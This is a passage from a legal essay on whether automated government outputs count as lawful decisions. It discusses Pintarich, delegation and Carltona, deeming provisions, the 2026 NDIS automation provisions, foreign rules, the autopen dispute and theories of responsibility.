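The majority also mentioned a narrower ground, which they did not need to rely on. The tax statute allowed a waiver only if the Commissioner was "satisfied" of certain things, and nothing showed that Celantano had been satisfied of any of them. On this ground, the need for thought would come from the statute's wording rather than from the meaning of "decision". A statute that entitled everyone with 12 points to a benefit would not require anyone to be satisfied of anything, so a program might be able to apply it without a human mental process.

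### Justice Kerr's dissent

Kerr agreed that Finn had described what usually happens, but thought the description was a poor benchmark for Pintarich's letter. In most judicial review cases, someone claims that an apparent decision is legally defective, so judges concentrate on what separates a valid decision from an invalid one and have little reason to ask what the two have in common. Kerr thought this common minimum was the real issue in *Pintarich*.

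Kerr asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Both answers favoured Pintarich. The office had given Celantano the request, he had the power to grant it, and he meant to create a letter and send it. His failure to check the text meant only that he had not made the decision he intended to make. Kerr compared this to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without reading it. He also observed that a court's order is still a decision when it does not express what the judge intended, and that courts can correct such errors under a procedure called the slip rule.

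Kerr's test applies where an authorised person does something that looks like a decision on a matter actually before them. Appearance alone would not be enough, so someone who received a tax demand from a dog catcher could safely ignore it.

He objected mainly that the majority's approach would let officials disown their letters by arguing that the letters did not match what they were thinking. He also found it artificial that the tax office accepted the letter as its decision on time to pay while denying that it was a decision on the interest. Celantano had dealt with both in the same conversations. And the bank had relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, so the loss might not fall on him alone.

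Some of the facts favour the tax office more than Kerr's account suggests. Three days after the letter, the office issued a statement showing that Pintarich still owed $1,166,902, and it issued two more in January before he paid. He or his accountant might have asked about them. Holding an agency to everything it sends is also risky, because a faulty template could accidentally waive interest for thousands of people.

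Kerr's approach allows some such accidents to be corrected. The law sometimes lets an agency treat a decision with a serious legal defect as no decision at all, but the Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that the letter had such a defect. Kerr would have required the office to show that the letter was legally defective, whereas the majority let it succeed by showing that one officer had not reached a particular conclusion. Kerr's burden seems fairer, because the office designed the template and Pintarich could not have known what Celantano thought.

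Kerr also expected technology to make the majority's approach outdated. He wrote that complex decisions made without human mental processes were rapidly becoming unexceptional, and that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static". But the template in *Pintarich* did not assess anything, and his reasons for ruling in Pintarich's favour depend on an authorised officer who was doing his job. The way Finch was refused is normal practice at her agency, and most people would take a letter bearing Holt's name to be a decision. It is less clear that her refusal differs from the dog catcher's tax demand, because the power belongs to Holt, and he never received her claim or acted on it.

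### Granting one permit and refusing another

Kerr found support in *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015), a case from Western Australia. Two organisations had asked the shire, a local council, for permits to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day in May 2014. The shire granted one application, and the other applicant wanted to challenge the refusal. Chief Justice Martin held that the shire had decided to refuse the second application, even if nobody had thought about refusing it, because granting one permit necessarily meant rejecting the other. Martin warned against treating Finn's description as a rule that every decision needs mental engagement.

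Moshinsky and Derrington replied that Martin, in *Polo*, had to decide whether there was a "decision" under a statute that let people seek review, while they had to decide whether an official had exercised a power. They accepted that Finn's description might not apply to every issue.

Because of this limit on the ruling, a court could follow the majority and still allow Finch to appeal. "Decision" would then have a narrower meaning when a court asks whether the agency has used its power than when it asks whether a citizen can complain. That is untidy, but the two questions serve different purposes. An agency may have good reason to correct a letter it never meant to send, and a citizen needs some way to challenge a result that the agency treats as final.

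*Polo* does not fit Finch's case exactly. Somebody at the shire considered the successful application, and choosing it meant refusing the other, whereas nobody at Finch's agency considered any individual claim. The nearest equivalent is the choice of the 12-point cut-off, which meant that she was refused once the program gave her 11 points.

The majority in the Federal Court of Australia also tried to limit the practical effect of their ruling. They conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and make official letters less dependable, but they thought a mismatch between a letter and an officer's intentions was unlikely to arise often. They added that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion, and that Pintarich's letter could be read in more than one way.

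Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, and Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agrees. She cites a 2017 news report that listed 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, which expressly let computers make decisions. These figures show how widely government relies on automation, but they do not count cases like Pintarich's. His letter went wrong because a template contained a sentence its user did not expect, and no statute had authorised the template to decide anything. Neither Kerr nor Huggins estimates how often that happens.

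### Whether existing law can absorb automation

On 17 October 2018, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused Pintarich permission to appeal because his appeal had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). Such a refusal does not endorse everything in the lower court's judgment, so the High Court did not settle the disagreement between Kerr and his colleagues.

The published reaction was largely critical. The Tax Institute's commentator thought the legal question of whether the office had made a decision was interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system. According to Huggins, even the tax office's Second Commissioner, Neil Olesen, agreed before a Senate committee that the mistaken letter was not a good look for the agency. He said the agency would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable. *‘It is a bad look’*, a journal article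 on the case, takes its title from a similar remark by a senior tax officer.

Critics of the judgment propose different changes to the law. Huggins argues that the legal idea of a decision should evolve, because people harmed by automated errors may otherwise have few ways to get those errors corrected. *Deliberation and automation* (2019) accepts either a flexible, modern reading of existing principles or the development of new ones. The choice affects how quickly the law can change, because judges can reinterpret existing principles in the next case that comes before them, while some new principles might have to wait for Parliament.

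The argument for relying on existing law is stronger than the result in *Pintarich* suggests. *Polo* shows that a court can find a decision without a specific mental act. Under the presumption of regularity, courts also presume that an official who purports to use a power has met the conditions for using it, unless there is evidence otherwise. Mr Pintarich relied on this presumption, but the majority found no need to consider it.

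Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* gives a Canadian example of ordinary principles dealing well with software. In *Barre* (2022), an official had withdrawn refugee status from two people after comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. They objected that the comparisons had probably come from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women and other women of colour. The court did not need a new theory of what a decision is to set this one aside. It did so mostly because the official gave inadequate reasons for refusing to look into whether the government had used such software.

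But a human official decided the case in *Barre*, and the court could examine that official's reasons. If a program had withdrawn the refugees' status, the court might have had no reasons to examine. Daly also points out that a court reviews a decision on the information before the decision-maker, which may include very little about how the software worked. Existing law therefore seems able to deal with officials who use software, but it is less prepared for software that produces the result by itself.

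Daly describes the argument that a machine's decision is "no decision at all" as an intriguing possibility. He adds that a statute authorising the technology would undercut the argument, though the agency would still have to obey the rest of administrative law.

The mental-process test could also protect someone from a result that nobody considered, a reason to keep it that critics tend to overlook. Pintarich wanted the letter to stand because it saved him money, but Finch would lose if her refusal stood. If the refusal is not a decision, her claim is still open.

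### When there is no decision to challenge

That protection helps Finch only if she can enforce it. Australia's main statute on judicial review, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, lets people ask a federal court to review a "decision". If the agency successfully argues that the refusal of her claim was not a decision, the court may have to dismiss her application. She would still have no benefit, and the agency would have avoided review because it never considered her claim.

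Pintarich did not face this difficulty because he could challenge the decision that the office had clearly made in May 2016, whereas Finch has only the letter.

Even a real decision may not be open to review. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990) the High Court held that a reviewable decision will generally be final, or operative and determinative, at least in a practical sense. A conclusion reached on the way to the final decision does not ordinarily qualify. The Court summarised the same principle in *Griffith University v Tang* (2005). There, a doctoral student excluded by her university could not use Queensland's equivalent statute, because the university had not made its decision "under an enactment" in the required sense. The appeal judges in *Pintarich* thought *Bond* and *Tang* gave little help in deciding whether the tax office had made a decision, since those cases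 are about which decisions a court may review.

Together, the two requirements could leave Finch with no decision to challenge. People at the agency presumably thought about how many points each answer should earn and where to put the cut-off, but they weren't deciding her claim. The program's total of 11 points is about her, but it is only a step towards the result, so under *Bond* she probably couldn't challenge it separately. The refusal is final, but on the majority's test in *Pintarich* it is not a decision, because nobody reached a conclusion about her. The same could happen at any agency that leaves the design to people and the last step to a program.

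Finch could still use the 1977 Act, which also covers a failure to make a decision, by arguing that Holt has a duty to decide her claim and has not done so. But success would only get her claim considered, while a tribunal hearing an ordinary appeal might be able to grant it. She would also need to know that the agency had not really decided her claim, and she could hardly learn that from a letter that looks like any other refusal.

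It would be simpler for courts to read "decision" broadly in statutes that give people a right of review, as Martin did in *Polo*. The agency has closed Finch's file and treats the claim as settled, so it has little ground to object if a court finds that it made a decision. The majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* allows this reading, because they distinguished *Polo* and did not reject it.

Someone who has relied on a favourable letter may have other arguments. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office was subject to an estoppel, which prevents someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on to their detriment. He did, but all three judges refused permission because the tax office would probably have run the first hearing differently, and might have called other witnesses,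 if he had raised these arguments then. The Federal Court of Australia therefore did not decide whether either argument could have succeeded. Neither would help Finch, who wants the benefit but has not relied on anything.

### Changes before Parliament

Parliament could remove much of the difficulty by deeming a program's result to be an official's decision. The main measures in the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 deal instead with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders the decisions of federal officials, and with migration cases in the courts. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre's *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, objects to three of the bill's main measures, none of which would change what counts as a decision. They would let registrars dismiss applications that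 have no reasonable prospects of success, let tribunal members give decisions in migration cases orally, and require applicants to verify their identity.

The plan for oral decisions does affect the outward act. In *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, a speech supporting the Bill, opposition member of parliament Wallace (2026) explains that the 35-day limit for going to court would run from notification of the oral decision. The applicant would ordinarily have 14 days to ask for written reasons, and the tribunal another 14 days to supply them. The decision would already be final, but the written reasons, which are the best evidence of the thinking behind it, could arrive four weeks later, leaving the applicant only seven days to study them and find a legal error.

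The Bill would also make it easier to correct certain obvious errors, and Wallace says his party wants the government to consider a similar remedy for clear administrative mistakes in migration decisions. This resembles the slip rule that Kerr mentioned, in which a mistaken decision stands until someone corrects it through a set procedure. However, Taylor (2026), in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill*, reports that the Law Council is concerned that the Bill would remove the tribunal's capacity to reconsider its own decisions. It is more tempting to argue that a mistaken letter was never a decision when a public body cannot easily correct its mistakes.

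The NDIS Bill's reference to a state of mind "being formed", which iTnews quotes, is closer to the issue in *Pintarich*. If someone objected that no official had formed a view, an agency could cite those words to defend its legal power, but they would not show that anyone had considered the claimant.

A separate bill from a member of parliament, described by Chaney (2026), would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and create a right to fast review. This right would help Finch if it covered any automated result that an agency treats as final, but if it covered only "decisions" without defining the word, the agency could still argue that she had nothing to challenge.

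## How authority to decide is given and why it must be stated

Thinking a case through does not give anyone the power to decide it. Suppose the clerk at Dora Finch's agency had studied Finch's file for a week and written the refusal herself. The clerk would have met even the majority's test in *Pintarich*, the tax-letter case, because she reached a conclusion and expressed it. Finch would still have a good objection, because the statute gives the power to refuse claims to R. Holt, not to the clerk.

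In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin discussed utterances that perform an act instead of describing one, such as naming a ship or making a bet. Such an utterance takes effect only if there is an accepted procedure for it, the right person uses the procedure in the right circumstances, and the participants carry it out correctly and completely. Otherwise it misfires, and the act does not take place. In one of Austin's examples, a stranger smashes the bottle against a ship's hull and announces a name he has chosen. The ship does not get that name, however clearly he speaks, because he was not appointed to name it.

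Austin classed a missing intention as an abuse of the procedure rather than a misfire, which would void the act. Someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised. The dispute in *Pintarich* fits this distinction quite well. The majority treated the officer's failure to reach a conclusion as a misfire, while Justice Kerr treated it more like an abuse and would have let the letter stand.

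Under Austin's conditions, a program's refusal of benefits could take effect if there were an accepted procedure for a program to refuse them. But whoever relies on the procedure has to show that it exists and that it covers this program and this kind of claim. In games and families, such procedures can develop through habit. A public agency that refuses someone an income needs a firmer basis, because otherwise it could expand its own legal powers by repeatedly acting beyond them.

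### From the statute to the person who acts

Finch's statute gives the holder of an office, currently Holt, the power to refuse claims. He can't consider every claim himself, and the law allows two main ways of sharing the work.

One way to give authority is delegation. A delegate uses the power in her own right and on her own judgement. Under an old rule, often quoted as *delegatus non potest delegare*, she may not pass it on again unless the statute allows this. The legislature chose who should hold the power, and each further delegation moves it further from that choice. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board held delegated power to discipline dock workers but left the port manager to suspend them. The English Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect.

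Legislatures can relax the rule, as Australia's 2026 NDIS legislation does. The responsible minister can now set maximum prices in a legal instrument that refers to price lists on the agency's website. When the agency edits a list, the legal maximum changes, so the agency is arguably using part of the minister's power. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a clause that authorises any sub-delegation this involves. The drafters evidently thought the agency needed express authority to edit a list if doing so could change the law.

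The same legislation also widens ordinary delegation. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, a late amendment lets NDIS regulator employees at one specified senior grade ban unsafe providers. Anyone banned can check whether the person who made the order held that grade.

Holt's other option comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War, a senior civil servant requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to perform personally, so a responsible official may act for the minister, and the official's decision is the minister's decision. The minister must answer to Parliament for the decision and for any unsuitable choice of official. Under this *Carltona* principle, the minister has not delegated the power,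 so the rule against sub-delegation does not apply.

The principle now covers some office-holders who, like Holt, are not ministers. In *O'Reilly v Commissioners of the State Bank of Victoria* (1983), Australia's High Court accepted that a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation could let officers use his delegated power in his name. The officer who sent Pintarich's letter worked under such an arrangement.

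Some statutes require the office-holder to act in person. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape and was convicted for it. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed his convictions because the law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention personally. The order was therefore invalid, even though the junior minister may well have considered it carefully and it had looked valid for 47 years.

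An official with *actual authority* has permission to act, whether by delegation or under *Carltona*. *Apparent authority* arises when an organisation leads outsiders to believe that someone may act for it. If a company lets a man behave as its managing director, his contracts may bind it even though the board never appointed him. Courts are much less willing to apply apparent authority to public powers, since an agency cannot normally enlarge its legal powers by giving a false impression of them. Holt's name at the foot of Finch's letter therefore doesn't authorise the program, even though it makes the refusal look authorised.

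Software can also give the impression that it has authority to decide. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. It based the award on careless misinformation, so it did not need to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules.

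### Whether a program can be a delegate

Australia's general law of delegation shows why a program makes a poor delegate, although New Zealand's minister spoke of delegating decisions to an automated process. Under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, if a power depends on its holder's opinion or state of mind, a delegate may use it based on their own. The law then treats the delegate's act as the original holder's. The delegate's judgement therefore replaces the holder's, but Finch's program has no judgement that could replace Holt's.

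Lawyers can instead treat the program as an instrument, like a rubber stamp, as courts have done in private law for some time. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning treated a machine at a car park entrance as the owner's means of making an offer to motorists. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was harder, because the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when a trading program sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, reasoning that the program would always respond to the same input in the same way.

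This reasoning suits Finch's program, but it covers only what somebody decided. A stamp normally carries out a decision about the document it marks. The program applies a 12-point cut-off that somebody chose, but nobody made a choice about Finch herself. With a system built on a large language model, even the people who installed it might not know how it would treat her file, so a court would learn little from what they were thinking when they set it up. Such a system might work more like a delegate, but it would still need a law that made it one, and somebody would still have to answer for it.

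Holt could rely on *Carltona* only if it covers the program, which seems doubtful. The practical argument for covering it is strong, since no office-holder can deal personally with thousands of claims, and a computer helps more than any clerk could. But Lord Greene relied on responsible officials, whom a minister could choose for their suitability. British legislators also seem to have doubted that the principle extended to computers. The Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer acting under the minister's authority to make benefit decisions, and separately allows a computer to make them if such an officer is responsible for its operation. The second permission would hardly be necessary if a computer already counted as an official.

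If a statute does not permit a computer to make a decision, an automated decision can be invalid. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a British tax tribunal held a late-filing penalty invalid because the law required an officer to impose it, and a computer had done so. Parliament responded in the Finance Act 2020 by allowing the tax authority to perform such functions by computer and treating this as having always been the law. This protected a great many past penalties, but it also meant that taxpayers with a good legal objection could lose it afterwards.

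### What a deeming provision does

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, advises that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision under legislation. Software that does routine office work, such as allocating ministerial letters to staff, is an example the Attorney-General's Department gives of automation that needs no statute. The department acknowledges that the 46 authorising laws it counted in 2024 are not entirely consistent. Some only permit automation, while newer ones tend to add safeguards.

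A typical set of clauses, adapted to Finch's statute, would look like this:

1. The Director of Claims may arrange for computer programs, under the Director's control, to make any decision that the Director may make under this Act.
2. A decision that a program makes under such an arrangement counts as the Director's decision.
3. The Director may replace a program's decision if satisfied that it is wrong.

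The first clause provides the authority that Finch's agency lacks, but only if Holt makes an arrangement, and the program can do only what he could lawfully have done. If a supplier switched the program on without such an arrangement, the second clause would not apply to its refusals.

The second clause, the deeming provision, is the most important. It would give Finch a name to put in her appeal, and it would make it hard for Holt to escape review by arguing that there was no decision. The third clause would have helped the tax office in *Pintarich*, because it lets an official correct a mistake without having to claim that the first result never existed.

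According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a provision authorising automation must nominate a natural person, by position or title, as having "ultimate responsibility for the decision". Drafters should choose the nominee based on who holds the power under the statute, usually the minister or a senior figure such as the head of the agency. But the list of options also includes an organisation with its own legal personality, even though that is not a natural person. Under that option, Finch would learn from the statute only that the agency is responsible, which she already knew. Its note is expressly not a statement of official policy, so it guides drafters without binding Parliament.

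Critics can fairly object that a deeming provision names a decision-maker even when nobody has exercised judgement. Older forms of deeming avoid this objection because they attribute one person's actual judgement to another, as when the law treats a delegate's decision as the office-holder's, or an official's decision as the minister's. If nobody considered Finch's claim, there is no judgement to attribute to anyone.

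Some questions need very little judgement. If a benefit goes to everyone over 67, a program can check dates of birth, and Finch would gain nothing from having an official repeat the subtraction. Deeming works well there because she mainly lacks someone to complain to. The objection to deeming is much stronger when the statute requires the Director to be "satisfied" that a claimant can't manage her daily life. A clause that treats the refusal as Holt's decision does not obviously treat him as having been satisfied of anything. Parliament could add that too, but it would then be pretending that he had considered the claim as the statute was designed to make him do.

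Deeming also does not show that Holt has accepted responsibility for the refusals, because Parliament can attach his name to every one of them without asking him.

### The NDIS automation power

The government introduced the NDIS bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The bill went beyond ordinary deeming by extending automation to discretion, evaluative judgement and states of mind.

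Under the automation provisions, the agency's chief executive may arrange in writing for programs to act "under the CEO's oversight". The Act allows this for four of its sections, which concern the contents of older-style plans, the payment of claims, the formal requirements for a claim and maximum prices. The minister can add more sections by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. Whatever a program does under an arrangement counts, for all purposes, as the chief executive's own act.

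Where a power involves discretion, judgement or a state of mind, the chief executive must also publish a standard operating procedure listing circumstances in which the program must always reach a specified result. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect, and the result must be consistent with how the chief executive might decide. After concerns were raised in the Senate inquiry, the bill was amended to require that a draft be published seven days before the procedure is made.

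The government's case relies heavily on scale. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, or between seven and eight every second, which staff could not handle by hand. In one of the memorandum's examples, the agency may not pay a claim unless the chief executive is satisfied that it meets certain requirements, including a time limit. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a program can check the time limit by comparing two dates. In another example, a program approves a low-cost item of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the person's plan, and sends any claim that fails either test to a human.

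These examples show that the phrase "state of mind" is less alarming than it sounds. The chief executive decides in advance that certain facts will always be enough, and the Act treats the presence of those facts as satisfaction, even though the program forms no state of mind in the philosophers' sense.

The critics' concerns are more serious when the procedure produces refusals. In its submission on the automation provisions, the Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, warned of "hidden limitations on internal and external review". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel notes that Senate committees check whether automation will fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that deserve individual attention. A procedure that fixes what must "always" happen seems designed to fetter discretion in this way, at least for the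 cases it covers.

The government replies that cases outside the listed circumstances go to a person, but this protects only people whose cases don't match the list. If Finch's agency had a similar procedure and listed "a total below 12 points" as a ground for refusal, her claim would match it. Her fluctuating condition would not send her file to a person, because the program would not check for it. The safeguard therefore depends on whether the people who write the list think of cases like hers.

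A second difficulty is that the chief executive may have to consider corrections personally. The chief executive may replace the program's result if satisfied that it was not "correct or preferable", and may backdate the change to the day of the original. But to keep responsibility with the chief executive, the Act bars delegation of any power that relates to automation. According to the memorandum, these are the only powers with an express bar. Read literally, the bar also covers the power to replace results. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 results a day to consider replacing. Other staff could still correct some of them through ordinary internal review, where a right to it exists, but the Act creates no new review rights for automated actions that lack them.

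NDIS law normally stops anyone involved in a decision from conducting its internal review. Under the deeming provision, the chief executive counts as having made every automated decision, so the Act adds an exception that allows the chief executive to review them personally. This is sensible, since the chief executive will probably never have seen the case before, but it means the Act treats the decision as the chief executive's own without applying one of the usual consequences.

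The Act also limits what a claimant can do if the safeguards fail. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do, and notices that the law already requires must mention that a computer acted. Breaking either duty does not invalidate the result. The government argues that doubt about the validity of thousands of daily payments could interrupt people's support, and that courts can still review the results. These arguments are reasonable for payments, but when a claim is refused, the rule leaves a person who was never told that a program had acted with no remedy for that failure, though she could still challenge the refusal on other grounds.

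The automation provisions are now law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the Senate amendments of 18 August lists no change to them, so the text the House of Representatives passed in July appears final on this point. The Governor-General signed the bill on 20 August. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026 and in force. The automation provisions were due to start on 27 August, the seventh day after assent.

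As of 1 December 2026, the NDIS website lists automated action among the changes already in effect. The agency promises there that staff will still handle anything complex or discretionary, including decisions about plans. The Act allows more automation than that promise does. The government left the sections on the new planning process off the list of provisions that can be automated because it had not settled how computers would be used there, but the minister could add them later if satisfied that this was appropriate. The website's wording may have no legal force, so a participant may be unable to hold the agency to it.

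### Plans for general rules

Australia still regulates automated decisions statute by statute. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful debt-recovery scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. The government agreed to consider both, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework in November 2024. When the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, she said the promised framework still did not exist.

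Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) uses aged care as its main cautionary example. She says that an algorithm's funding results were final for most of a year, and that the government's eventual fix lets staff override only results that are "clearly incorrect". Her bill would apply its oversight and review requirements across the whole of government. It is a private member's bill and cannot pass the House of Representatives without the support of the government, which has a majority there.

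New Zealand has changed its benefits law before completing its general review of government automation. On 29 May 2026, the government announced that a bill allowing wider automation of welfare decisions had passed its third reading. It says the ministry will automate only straightforward decisions that require no discretion, which is a narrower promise than the terms of the NDIS Act. New Zealand's Law Commission announced the general review the same year, and the Law Commission of England and Wales included the subject in the reform programme it published in 2025. Neither commission appears to have published final recommendations, so the general law in both countries is roughly unchanged.

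### Limits on the type of decision

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is roughly a binding decision in an individual case, so a fully automated result can count as a decision under German law.

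The restriction is narrower than it first appears. A margin of assessment is an area where courts defer to the authority's judgement, but German courts usually review vague legal terms in full. A term such as "reliable" might therefore require a difficult judgement without creating such a margin. The section also doesn't govern most social benefits. A separate provision in the Social Code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to consider important facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic process would miss. That duty would help Finch more than a ban on automating discretion, provided the form let her describe her condition.

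A legal system can also manage without a nominated person. In Germany, an automated administrative act may omit the signature and name of any official, but it must identify the issuing authority. Omitting the name is more candid than printing Holt's on a letter he has never seen. The recipient can easily find the authority but has no particular person to question.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are more specific about individual responsibility. The Finnish constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions, which causes a problem if no civil servant acts in a case. The rules allow an authority to automate a matter only if it requires no case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, which in practice excludes systems that learn their own rules from data.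 Before using the process, the authority must formally decide to adopt it and identify who is responsible, so officials are legally liable for the system's design and supervision.

Under the Finnish approach, Finch's agency could let a program add up her points once an official had assessed how she manages from day to day. It could not rely on the form alone if her claim needed individual consideration. There would still be nobody who had personally decided to refuse her claim, but the people who designed the process would be responsible for that design. This matches what they did more closely than a clause under which the head of the agency is deemed to have decided her claim.

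### The autopen dispute

The President of the United States has some powers that nobody else can use, including approving bills and granting pardons. Presidents have long used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, and since 2025 politicians have argued about whether some of Joe Biden's official acts are invalid because his staff used one.

The Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to sign it. In 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that he may do this by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, for instance by autopen, because the established legal meaning of signing includes having someone else apply one's signature. The office also said that the president must still make the decision to approve the bill himself. In Austin's terms, the machine can carry out part of the procedure but cannot replace the person the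 procedure requires. Barack Obama used an autopen in 2011 to sign an extension of surveillance powers while he was in France.

In March 2025 Donald Trump declared that pardons Biden had given to members of a congressional committee were void because an autopen had signed them and, he claimed, Biden knew nothing about them. In June he ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the machine to exercise Biden's powers. Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself. In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that it considered autopen actions void unless written approval from the time could be traced to Biden. The committee's Democrats replied that every White House official who testified had said Biden carried out his duties. In November Trump announced that he was cancelling everything Biden had signed by autopen.

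Trump makes two claims, that a machine signature is invalid and that Biden did not know what was being signed. The first claim is weak. The 2005 opinion contradicts it for bills, and the Constitution does not mention a signature for pardons. In *Rosemond v. Hudgins* (2024), a federal appeals court said that clemency need not even be in writing. The second claim would be serious if true, because an aide has no power to issue a pardon without the president's approval. A machine signature shows that somebody operated the machine, but not whether the president approved. A handwritten signature is better evidence of his involvement, though people sign documents they haven't read.

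The committee's demand for written approval would make such disputes easier to resolve and is a sensible rule for future presidents. But missing paperwork doesn't prove that Biden made no decision, and a congressional committee cannot cancel a pardon by adding a requirement afterwards. The presumption of regularity also protects Biden's acts unless someone produces evidence against them. *Rosemond* shows the limits of informal evidence, since the prisoner said Trump had commuted his sentence during a telephone call and the court was not persuaded that he had.

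The hardest cases involve large groups. Biden told *The New York Times* in July 2025 that he had approved the clemency decisions orally. He and his aides confirmed that, for some large categories of prisoners, he had approved the criteria but not each name. Staff then worked out who qualified. After some late changes to the list, they ran the revised version through the autopen without going back to him.

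Biden was in a similar position to whoever chose the 12-point cut-off in Finch's case, although he held the power personally and seems to have adopted the criteria knowingly. There is a precedent for granting clemency by category. In 1977 Jimmy Carter issued a proclamation pardoning Vietnam draft evaders that described the group without listing its members. If Biden's criteria were equally definite, his staff only had to match records to them. But if his staff had to choose who deserved release, the 2005 opinion gives them no authority to do so.

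## What it takes to accept responsibility for a result

A deeming provision can make every refusal legally count as R. Holt's decision, but only Holt can accept responsibility for it. His memo promising to answer for the refusals looks like an attempt to do so. Whether he succeeds depends partly on which sense of "responsibility" he means.

### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role-responsibility). His drinking was responsible for the wreck because it caused it, although he blamed the storms, which can also be responsible in this sense (causal responsibility). The courts held him responsible, which exposed him to punishment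 and claims for damages (liability-responsibility). His doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control them (capacity-responsibility).

At the agency that refused Dora Finch's claim, these kinds of responsibility belong to different people and things. Holt's job is to deal with claims. The form, the program and the 12-point cut-off caused the refusal. If the refusal was unlawful and harmed her, a court would be more likely to hold the agency liable than any one member of staff. Unlike the program, the staff can understand and control what they do.

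Nobody has to agree to any of this, except perhaps to the role. Holt presumably took his post freely, but possibly years before the agency bought the program. *Moral Entanglement*, a paper on responsibility for what others do, distinguishes three meanings of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Holt assumes an obligation by signing the memo, but he admits no fault, and he fulfils the obligation only if he answers when someone asks.

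An obligation to answer is of little use to Finch unless somebody can demand the answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an agency, and Bovens (2005) allows the forum to be as intangible as God or the actor's own conscience.

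Holt's memo names tribunals and parliamentary committees, which help Finch more than Holt's conscience does. Both can question him, but what consequences he would face is less clear. If a tribunal replaces the refusal with a grant, Finch gets her benefit and Holt loses nothing, though a committee can embarrass him. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that consequences can also be positive, so a program that worked well might earn him credit.

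Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require acceptance. An unwilling official is accountable if a committee summons him and he has to answer. Someone can also sincerely accept responsibility in a private diary without being accountable to anyone else. An accountable party has accepted responsibility only if a forum can hold him to account for the result and he knowingly took that on.

### The responsibility gap

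*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. A machine's operator is usually responsible for what it does, as long as it works as the manufacturer specified. She can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it, and by following the manual she signals that she accepts responsibility. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

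His argument against extending this to learning machines goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a result only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
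3. They therefore lack enough control over some of its results.
4. The machine itself is not something that people can hold responsible. (Matthias largely takes this for granted.)
5. So there are some results for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

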